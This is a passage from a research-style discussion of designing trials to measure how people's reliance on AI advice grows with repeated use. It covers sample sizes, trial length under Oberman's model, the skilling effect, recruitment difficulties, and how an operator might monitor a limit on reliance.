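The growth in influence is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Comparing two values of M takes far more people than measuring one. An 80 percent chance of detecting this growth would require about 2,700 participants with one test decision each. With 992 participants, as in the personalisation trial, the growth would have to be about 0.17 to have the same chance of being detected. Giving each person several test decisions would reduce the number of participants needed.

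Some participants in each half should also make the decision without advice. This would measure what *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the skilling effect, the difference between the unaided decisions of people who have had repeated assistance and those of people who have had none. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that existing long-term studies track how people rely on AI but not whether they can still reason without it.

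How long the trial should last depends on how fast reliance grows. In Oberman's model, the remaining distance to the limit shrinks by the fraction η + δ each round. With η = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, reliance covers 95 percent of the distance in about 19 rounds. If both parameters are a tenth as large, the limit is the same, but reliance takes about 200 rounds to get that close, or more than six months of daily use. Only 7 percent of the eventual growth would then occur in a five-day trial.

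More participants can't make up for a trial that is too short. Suppose two assistants both have an η of 0.10, but reliance on the first never fades and reliance on the second fades by 5 percent per round. After two rounds, ε is 0.190 for the first and 0.185 for the second, and a trial would need about 95,000 people per group to detect the difference. After 30 rounds, the values are 0.96 and 0.66, and about 25 people per group would be enough.

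Recruiting people who are new to AI is getting harder. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults said they use AI daily. Researchers may have to settle for people who are new to one particular assistant, and habits from other assistants would make the measured growth too small. A developer may also update the model during the trial, so both halves should use the same version for the test decisions.

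Even a long trial covers only the models and messages it includes. Oberman shows that enforcing a limit on ε throughout the relationship does restrict how much control the user can lose from then on, though it does not undo earlier effects. An operator could monitor such a limit by occasionally randomizing harmless advice, such as which of two equally fast routes to take, and tracking M for each group of users. Enforcing it would be harder, because the operator would need a proven way to reduce people's reliance once M rose too high. Oberman adds that the people enforcing the limit would probably use AI themselves, so their reliance could grow too.
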